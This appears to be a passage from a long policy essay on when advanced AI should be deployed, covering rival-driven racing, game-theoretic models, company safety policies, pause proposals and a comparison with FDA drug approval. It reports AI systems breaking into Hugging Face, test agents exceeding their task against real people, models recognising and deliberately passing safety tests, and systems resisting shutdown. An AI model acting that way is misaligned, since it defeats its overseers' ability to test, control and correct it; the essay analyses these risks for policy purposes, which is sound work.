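Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for a time of perils, but he objects that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption, so spending less on consumption may do little to reduce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model answers his criticism of an earlier draft. In this model, technology creates the danger, and the hazard can still fall if β is greater than α. This makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows whether spending on safety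 can outpace the dangers of new technology indefinitely. In his 2020 version, Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly becomes less productive.

People can believe in a time of perils without favoring faster progress. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that the value of speeding up all progress depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, faster progress gives people more time at a high standard of living. If humanity's own technology causes the end, advancing progress by a year may bring the end forward by a year, and nothing makes up for the lost time. Because little is known about which is true, Ord suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

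Background extinction risk most strongly supports early deployment of advanced AI if that risk would persist without advanced AI and end with it.

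## Should a developer count its rivals as background risk?

A developer has good reason to count a rival as background risk only if deploying first would stop the rival and the rival's AI is more dangerous than the developer's own. If both are true, the danger from the rival can justify a much higher deployment risk than wars, pandemics or old age can. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, they create the danger each feared.

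### The argument from a careless rival

Suppose a careful developer has an AI with a deployment risk of 20 percent, and a careless one is about to finish an AI with a risk of 80 percent. If the careful developer holds back, the careless one will deploy and humanity will face the 80 percent risk. If the careful developer deploys first and its AI prevents the second launch, the risk falls by 60 percentage points. In that case it should deploy, even though a 20 percent risk is uncomfortable.

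The threshold formula, b/(b + r), seems to support even bigger gambles. If a rival creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and the developer's own safety progress is 10 percent a year, the threshold is

0.10/(0.10 + 0.10) = 50 percent.

For comparison, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year from non-AI causes gave a threshold of about 1 percent.

In this case, the formula tacitly assumes that deploying first stops the rival. If deploying first only halved the rival's hazard, the threshold would be 25 percent. If the rival carried on as before, the threshold would be zero, because the first deployment would add risk without removing any.

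An ordinary commercial release doesn't stop rivals from building their own AI, and it may give them a reason to hurry. An AI could stop them if it were powerful enough to block their work, or if its makers shared it so widely that nobody needed to build another. Blocking their work would give one company or government control over everyone else's technology, which is dangerous in itself.

The 50 percent figure also assumes that the rival's deployment would always end in catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival has a chance q of deploying each year, that its deployment risk is s, and that a success by either developer would end the danger. If the careful developer waits, its own deployment risk, P, falls at a rate of rP a year. But the rival may deploy first, which replaces a risk of P with a risk of s, at an expected cost of q(s − P) a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

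rP > q(s − P), or equivalently P > s × q/(q + r).

If q is 20 percent and s is 50 percent, the rival still causes a catastrophe at a rate of 10 percent a year, but the threshold is 33 percent instead of 50.

This threshold is always lower than s, so a developer should never hurry to beat a rival whose AI is no more dangerous than its own. Being slightly safer than the rival doesn't justify hurrying either. If the developer's risk is 20 percent and the rival's is 22 percent, the threshold is about 15 percent, so the developer should wait another three years even though the rival might deploy first.

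A rival's deployment can be catastrophic even if its engineers are careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If such a state used an AI that worked as intended to set up a dictatorship that nobody could ever escape, that would also be an existential catastrophe, so a developer could reasonably assign such a state a high s. This is one of the better reasons to fear losing a race, but it gives an American company no reason to hurry ahead of another American company.

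### When each developer is the other's background

Suppose two developers each have an AI with a deployment risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year, and each believes that the other poses a hazard of 10 percent a year. Both calculate that they should deploy once their own risk is below 50 percent, so both deploy immediately. If the two risks are independent and one developer's success doesn't stop the other from deploying, the total risk is 36 percent. If either developer had been alone and faced only a hazard of 0.1 percent a year from non-AI causes, it would have waited 30 years and deployed at a risk of 1 percent.

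Afterwards, each developer could say its fears were justified, since the other did deploy a dangerous system. But each deployed mainly because it expected the other to. The calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, when much of it is a response to the developer's own. A regulator with authority over both companies would tell both to wait.

The developers also can't both be right that the other is more dangerous. If they agreed their systems were equally risky, neither would have a safety reason to go first.

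Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush out safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company develops good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He acknowledges a tension, because the approach works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### When sharing safety techniques adds risk

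Binder noticed another problem with his model. Most governments and companies care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and their own survival is usually in more danger. A government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by nuclear war would use that figure as b. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, it would accept a deployment risk of 9 percent, even though the right threshold for humanity might be 1 percent.

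Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could raise the total risk. Suppose the government's AI has a deployment risk of 12 percent, so the government plans to wait nearly three years. Then a foreign laboratory publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 8 percent, which is below the government's threshold, so the government deploys immediately.

Whether publishing the technique left the world worse off depends on what would have happened during those three years. If a more careful developer would have deployed first at a risk of 2 percent, publishing the technique added six percentage points of risk. But if the government would have waited and then deployed at 9 percent, the technique helped slightly. Binder's warning therefore applies mainly to techniques that lead a reckless developer to deploy ahead of a careful one, not to safety research in general.

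### Two firms that can stop

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that such a pause would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all prefer to stop might keep going.

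Their model has two firms that improve their technology at the same steady pace until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk of this depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning money from what they have built.

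A firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage increase in its profits from progress exceeds the percentage chance of disaster. Competition makes firms continue for longer, because progress also wins customers from the rival. In one of the paper's examples, two firms that always split the market evenly would stop when the hazard reached 0.3 per unit of time. If the firm with better technology won a larger share, they might continue until the hazard reached 0.8.

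The two firms would go no further if each could immediately see what the other was doing. A firm that stopped there would know that its rival would notice and stop too, so neither would have to fear the other racing ahead.

This reassurance no longer holds if news travels slowly. A firm that stops may lose customers and remain exposed to the disaster for a long time before its rival finds out and stops too. If the delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, meaning that neither would change its strategy on its own. Faster news rules out a race that never ends, but each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may continue for some time after both should have stopped.

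Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. The table shows the results of their main numerical example when a firm takes an average of two units of time to learn that its rival has stopped. In this example, a race leads to disaster after an average of one unit of time.

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | Outcome if both are in fact rational |
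|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9 to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Stopping becomes more likely as trust rises; at 50%, the chance of an endless race is at most about 4% |

These percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example, in which racing is a very bad bet. The qualitative result is more useful. The careless-rival argument assumes that the other side will never stop, and in this model, believing that strongly enough guarantees disaster even if it is false.

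Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust is low. Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, both firms may still stop at once. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race, because the delay is short enough that each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A firm is willing to stop first only if news arrives in less than 0.6 units.

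Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after both firms stop and grows with the most advanced technology they have reached. High background risk then makes firms more reckless, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. Suppose a firm discounts future profits by 5 percent a year, and its next step would permanently add one percentage point to the yearly hazard. If the hazard is already 1 percent, the step has to raise profits by about 17 percent to be worthwhile. If it is already 20 percent, a gain of about 4 percent is enough, because the firm has much less expected future profit to lose.

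### Rivals in company safety policies

Some developers' safety rules take competitors' behavior into account. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. But in 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon afterwards.

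In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So the clause may change.

Anthropic's original policy made a firmer promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Critics objected that the old version had read as an unconditional promise, and that making it depend on what other companies did was a massive change.

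Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's regular risk reports should disclose when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little marginal risk because of the danger competitors already pose.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model of similar ability prevent little harm. They may also drive customers to the less careful company. A company under enough pressure will probably relax its rules anyway, so it is better to set conditions for doing so and require the company to announce the change.

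But this reasoning works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little. If the danger is that an AI escapes its developers' control, each new system is another chance for things to go wrong. Two systems that each carry an independent 5 percent risk carry 9.75 percent between them, so the second adds almost as much as the first. (It adds less if the two systems would fail for the same reasons.)

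Clauses like these can also lower standards throughout the industry. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival, so how far its standards can fall depends on the rival's. If every company had the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them, with the others only slightly above it. A company also has an interest in concluding that its own release adds no meaningful risk. GovAI notes that company frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a weakness in them could spread beyond the companies that wrote them.

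A rivals clause is easiest to defend if it covers only misuse, applies only after a comparable system is available, and lets someone other than the company decide whether it applies. OpenAI's clause meets the second requirement. In a policy paper on federal regulation, OpenAI itself argues that decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one company.

### Proposals to slow the race

Instead of accepting more risk because of rivals, governments could try to slow the rivals down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with four options for the United States:

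- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models.
- Minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (for example, 70 percent) and for published safety research (25 percent).
- A rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps at least nine months old, to help with AI research.
- A cap on each company's existential risk, such as 1 percent a month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

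The AI Futures Project considers the cap the best of these if governments can implement it well, because it rewards companies for being safer and not just slower. But it depends on assessors who can estimate such risks accurately and resist pressure from the companies, and on a government that doesn't misuse their judgments.

Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together run a risk over a year of

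1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30 percent.

This figure is far above the thresholds that other background risks justified. Non-AI extinction risk justified at most about 1.6 percent with safety progress of 10 percent a year, and ordinary deaths justified about 6 percent at today's death rate. The AI Futures Project admits that its figure is enormously high and contrasts it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

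The figure is so high because of rivals. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the cap at a level the United States could achieve alone if China didn't regulate its own companies. In its example, the cap cuts the total risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. So the 1 percent is an estimate of what might be feasible in a race and doesn't show that a 30 percent yearly risk is acceptable.

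A pause could also slow the rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies paused, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. If that is right, part of the risk that American companies attribute to China depends on how fast they themselves move.

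In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also wants to use the lead to buy time. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned systems might do with greater abilities.

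Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom similarly argues that safety research is most productive once researchers have the actual system, although Amodei wants the extra time before models reach critical levels of capability.

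Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, followed by international coordination. In his November essay, he adds principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in the same essay. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

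### Limiting both risk and delay

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to avoid falling too far behind schedule. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's example, full-speed development takes 18 months, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake a developer that fell further behind.

The answer depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving would take about 2.9 months even if a company used all its computing power for safety. The research would then take at least 17 months or so, which fits within the 30 months available. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the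 halvings would take more than 30 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

Gan finds a plan that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the company stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

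This plan fulfills both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The table shows the trade-off between safety and services to customers.

| Plan | Productivity needed to keep both promises (Gan's assumption = 100%) | Risk at Gan's assumed productivity | Value of services lost over five years |
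|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds the ceiling | 75% | None |
| Safety only for 7.5 months, then 40% of computing power for safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |
| Safety only for a year, then the usual 5% for safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% |
| Safety only for a year, then all spare computing power for safety | 69% | 2% | 13% |

The safest plan would be hard for a company to accept voluntarily, because its customers would get nothing for two and a half years.

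Gan describes the numbers in the scenario as "judgments, not estimates", and notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of only 5 to 10 percent, compared with the scenario's 75 percent. A lower starting risk would not change the productivity required if the regulator lowered the ceiling in proportion. But if the true productivity is close to zero, slowing down can make things worse because people live with dangerous systems for longer. In that case, the scenario's minimum shares for customers and safety research would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule restricting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

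The model also assumes that companies obey the rules, and it represents the rival only by the deadline. If the deadline allowed the United States only six months of delay, safety research would have to be at least 72 percent as productive as Gan assumes for any rule to satisfy both promises. An agreement with the rival that allowed three years of delay would lower that minimum to 32 percent.

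## Where does the comparison with drug approval fail?

The comparison fails mainly because a drug regulator can survive its mistakes. If the FDA approves a bad drug, some of the people who take it may die, but the agency can withdraw it and go on to approve better ones. A bad deployment of advanced AI could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards. An AI system may also behave well because it recognises a test, which no tumour can do. And in the United States, no agency has clear legal authority to refuse a deployment. (The comparison has other weaknesses too, since humanity's prognosis is far less certain than a cancer patient's and humanity has other remedies.)

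### Patients can refuse a drug

FDA approval only makes a drug available. Patients can still talk to a doctor and refuse it, which matters because they differ so much in how much risk they will accept. In the heart-failure study, the most risk-averse patients would have been worse off with the device even if it worked, but they could have refused it. People can't opt out of an AI deployment that might kill everyone, so a single decision has to serve both cautious people and desperate ones.

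Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no, but the driver did ask their permission. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has a stronger duty of restraint, because far more lives are at stake, the odds are unknown and hardly anyone has given permission.

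He grants that a new AI model could do much more good than saving five minutes, but he gives this too little weight. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, saving five minutes might well be worth a 1 percent risk, and Bostrom sees humanity's position as closer to that case.

Young people would also lose the most years of life if a deployment failed, though they gain the least from deploying sooner. Children would lose even more, and they can't vote. In medicine, a parent who consents for a child is supposed to consider what is good for the child, and a doctor wouldn't perform a dangerous operation on a healthy child to save her grandmother.

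Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC polling centre. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Eight percent said it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right.

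Polls do not consistently show that younger people are more cautious than older people. YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. But in an earlier Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want a slower pace.

These polls are good evidence that AI companies lack the American public's consent to the current pace. They are weaker evidence of Americans' views on the trade-off, because a question about pace doesn't mention the chance of a much longer life or of extinction. They also cover only one country, while a catastrophe would affect every country.

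Consent is hard to define here, since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a right to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical concept doesn't suit large engineering projects. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

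Supporters of early deployment can reply that a government would also impose a delay without everyone's consent. Someone with terminal cancer can't opt out of a pause. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product. But ordinary causes kill that many people in little more than an hour. If a successful deployment would prevent most deaths from ordinary causes, even a one-day delay would lead to more expected deaths than the one-in-a-million risk.

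This reply shows that consent alone can't settle the question, because neither choice has everyone's agreement. But a delay leaves people facing dangers they already faced, and voters can end it later, though too late for anyone who has died in the meantime. A failed deployment kills even people who would otherwise have lived for decades, and leaves nobody alive to change the policy. So the public's wish to go more slowly deserves considerable weight, at least until someone has asked people about the trade-off itself.

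### One failure can end the series

Three of the 90 cancer approvals in the Medicare study produced more than two-thirds of the life-years gained, which more than made up for the many drugs that failed. Successes can offset failures in this way because different patients take different drugs.

Suppose ten groups of 1,000 patients each have ten years left to live. Each group tries a different drug, which has a 90 percent chance of adding a year and a half to everyone's life and a 10 percent chance of killing the whole group. On average, nine groups gain a total of 13,500 life-years and one group loses 10,000. Approving all ten drugs is a good policy because it adds an average of about four months per patient.

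Now suppose that one group takes all ten drugs in quick succession. Its chance of surviving them all is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

If every drug works, everyone in the group has 25 years left. But one of the drugs will probably kill everyone, so the average is only about 8.7 years, less than the ten they would have had without any drugs. The odds are the same for each drug, but a later failure also destroys the years gained from earlier ones. The group would do best to stop after three drugs, because by then it has 14.5 years to lose and the next drug can add only 1.5.

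Humanity is in the position of that one group. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and his own is 2 percent. He meant this to cover the whole of AI development, but Häggström warns that a company might apply it to each new model. If the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases at 2 percent each. Keeping the total risk to 2 percent over 35 releases would mean limiting each one to about 0.06 percent.

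Doctors also learn from failures, whereas nobody would learn anything from human extinction. The disappointing Zepzelca trial, for example, helped doctors choose better treatments for the next patients.

Humanity may not face a long series of gambles, however. If the first superintelligence works and prevents every later catastrophe, humanity gambles only once. In that case, the overall record of drug approvals doesn't help justify the gamble, which has to be worth taking by itself because no later successes could make up for its failure.

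The risks from different models may not be independent either. If ten similar models have caused no disaster, that is some evidence that the eleventh is safe. This evidence is weakest when the new model is much more capable than the old ones, which is also when the risk is likely to be highest.

### Withdrawing an AI system

Whether anyone can withdraw an AI system depends on how its developer deployed it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or limit who uses it, which is a lot like taking a drug off the market. This becomes harder once hospitals and businesses depend on the model, and it doesn't undo harm already done.

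Other deployments are permanent. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the company can't recall them. It also can't take back dangerous knowledge that users have gained from a model, such as how to make a pathogen. A system that had copied itself beyond its developer's control might resist attempts to stop it, which no drug can do.

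Reversibility affects the deployment risk but not the acceptable-risk threshold, because a failure that people can reverse isn't an existential catastrophe. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if its developer releases it to everyone at the same time, and a gradual release would catch 70 percent of those failures in time. Gradual release then lowers the deployment risk to 6 percent. At the actual death rate, and if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, 6 percent is about today's threshold for people now alive, so they could deploy immediately instead of waiting about eight years. At the higher death rate that Bostrom assumes, the best wait without gradual release is only eight months, so gradual release would save less time, but it would still cut the risk at deployment from 18.6 to 6 percent. Gradual release could therefore be very valuable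 even to someone who cares mostly about speed.

Developers already release some models gradually. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a few partners, and the US government asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Gradual release makes AI more like medicine if it exposes dangerous systems while they are still weak enough to stop. Ordinary flaws, such as bad medical advice, would probably show up this way, but a system that was hiding its aims might wait to act. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might miss this.

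AI trials can also harm people outside them, whereas drug trials mainly endanger their volunteers. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

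This incident offers some support to both sides. AISI could stop, learn from the failure and improve its methods, which is how conditional approval is supposed to work. But it learned only after the agents had acted outside the test, and more capable agents might have done much worse. Häggström raises the related problem that a developer has to let its own staff use a model to test it, and a very persuasive model might manipulate them.

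### AI systems can recognise a test

A safety test is a surrogate endpoint. A developer can't directly observe whether a model will cause a catastrophe, so it observes how the model behaves in invented situations, such as one in which the model could disable the software that monitors it. Surrogates such as tumour shrinkage can mislead in medicine too, but safety tests have a further problem that tumour measurements don't, which is that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

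AI models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed nobody was checking.

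How much weaker depends on how many dangerous systems would pass deliberately. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system is dangerous. Safe systems always pass the test, and dangerous ones have a 20 percent chance of passing by luck. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8 percent.

The table shows what happens if some dangerous systems recognise the test and always pass.

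| Share of dangerous systems that pass deliberately | Chance of danger after one pass | After two passes | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 1.0% | Below 0.01% |
| Half | 13.0% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If half of the dangerous systems pass deliberately, repeating the test hardly helps, because most of the remaining risk comes from systems that would pass any number of times. A regulator who ignored this possibility would think that two passes had cut the risk to 1 percent, when it was above 11 percent.

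Häggström considers current testing "largely circular" because the tests are trustworthy only if the model isn't both able and inclined to deceive the testers, which is part of what the testers need to find out. He adds that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use.

He is right that passing such tests can't prove a system safe, but he goes too far in calling the procedure, strictly speaking, useless. Tests can catch dangerous systems that don't recognise they are being tested, and a failure is alarming either way. To get the risk very low, evaluators would also need a way to rule out deception, perhaps by examining the model's internal workings.

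Researchers can check AI safety tests by training models with hidden flaws and seeing whether evaluators find them. This is a bit like validating a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. But drug researchers can eventually measure how long patients lived. The equivalent result for AI is whether a catastrophe happens, and regulators can't wait for that result before deciding.

### Bostrom's model of safety testing

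Bostrom models how test results should affect the timing of deployment. In the model, the risk of deploying AGI is unknown when it first becomes available, and is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Safety work reduces this risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. Evaluators test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its true risk at that moment.

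In the scenario where AGI is ready now and later safety progress is slow, the first test comes after about two months. By then, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. The estimate falls to 24 percent if the system passes and rises to 64 percent if it fails. The developer then either deploys or waits for more safety work and another test.

The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. In this scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1 percent, 4.9 years if it was 50 percent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent.

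The table compares the best plan with tests to the best plan without them in three of Bostrom's eight scenarios. Each includes the early burst of safety progress, then five years of slower progress at the rate shown. Waits start when AGI becomes available.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at deployment without tests | Risk at deployment with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
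| AGI ready now, 5% a year after the burst | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| AGI ready now, 10% a year after the burst | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI in five years, 10% a year before and after the burst | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Tests improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, but by less than 4 percent. They don't always make deployment safer. In the middle row, the average risk rises slightly because good results let developers deploy about two years sooner.

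Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how rare and insensitive the tests are in his model. With 5 percent progress after the burst, evaluators run three tests in the first two years and don't run the fourth until about year six. A real developer could run many more, and researchers could learn from the failures what to fix, so the model may understate the value of good tests.

The model also assumes that a system's chance of failing a test always reflects how dangerous it is, so it excludes dangerous systems that pass deliberately. If every dangerous system recognised the tests and passed them on purpose, the results would contain no information about danger. Following Bostrom's rule could then do harm, because the developer would still treat each pass as a reason to deploy sooner.

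Testing helps only if the results can change the decision, and Bostrom stresses that decision-makers must be willing and able to respond to the evidence. A company that will deploy whatever the results, because a rival is close behind, gains only false reassurance from testing. Drug regulators have this problem too, as when the FDA fully approved Elevidys after its trial had missed the main goal.

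### Who can stop an AI deployment?

A drug company runs its own trials, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. In the United States, the developer of an advanced AI system usually does both, though the federal government has recently become more involved.

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework for federal agencies to assess advanced models. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies could give agencies early access to their models, but the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

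The government soon seemed to have more power in practice. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approved releases. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) asked whether the review was truly voluntary.

The administration finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system whose coverage was unclear.

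The Commerce Department has firmer power over exports. According to Mills, in June it required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Refusing a licence can keep a model from foreign customers, but it doesn't stop the company from using the model at home.

State laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers only 72 hours to report such incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer the law covers, because it applies only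 to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit might expose a company that ignored its own safety rules. But none of these state laws requires developers to get permission before deployment. A court could order a company to stop, but only if somebody sued on good legal grounds.

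The FDA isn't fully independent, since it relies on companies' data, and regulators can be too cautious because they fear blame for approving something harmful. Few outsiders understand a new model as well as its developer does. These are good reasons to give an AI regulator technical staff and make it consider the harm caused by delay, but they don't justify letting the company that profits from deployment be the only judge of whether it is safe.

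Informal government control isn't a good substitute for the FDA. Drug companies know roughly what evidence they need, and they can appeal if the FDA decides to withdraw a drug. Under a secret framework, an AI company may not know what standard it has to meet, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

### What conditional approval for AI would need

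The medical comparison still holds in that waiting does harm. If a system would have worked, people who die during a delay are victims of a mistake, just like patients who never got a good drug. A regulator that counted only the harm from deployment would wait too long.

The basic method of accelerated approval is also worth copying. An AI regulator could allow a limited deployment on early evidence and decide in advance what the developer must show to keep or expand it. The table gives a rough version of this approach.

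| Accelerated approval | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Approval for a particular disease | Permission for particular uses and users, with limits on what the system can access |
| Surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict a benefit | Tests that reliably catch deliberately flawed models, with separate evidence against deception |
| Confirmatory trial underway at approval | Monitoring in place before deployment, with fixed dates and results required for wider release |
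| Progress reports every 180 days | Prompt incident reports and regular access for outside evaluators |
| Withdrawal if the trial fails | A shutdown procedure that the developer has rehearsed, and no publication of the weights |
| The FDA | A public body that can refuse permission under published rules |

When a company misses a trial deadline, its drug usually stays on the market until the FDA acts. An AI regulator should avoid this problem. Permission to deploy an AI system could expire automatically after a few months unless the developer had produced the required evidence. The developer would then have a strong reason to finish on time, and the regulator wouldn't have to overcome the developer's objections to end a deployment that nobody had shown to be safe.

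The regulator would also have to add up the risk from every release by every developer. The FDA can judge each drug mostly on its own, but AI risks that are tolerable individually may be intolerable in total. Keeping the total low could mean limiting the risk from each release to well under 0.1 percent, and nobody can currently measure a risk that small by watching how a model behaves. For weaker systems, a developer may be able to show instead that the system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe.

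Requiring permission only for the public release of an AI system would come too late to prevent some dangers. Companies need the FDA's permission before they first test a new drug on people. Similarly, an AI regulator would need some control over whether a developer gives a powerful new system broad access to the developer's computers or uses it to build the next system.

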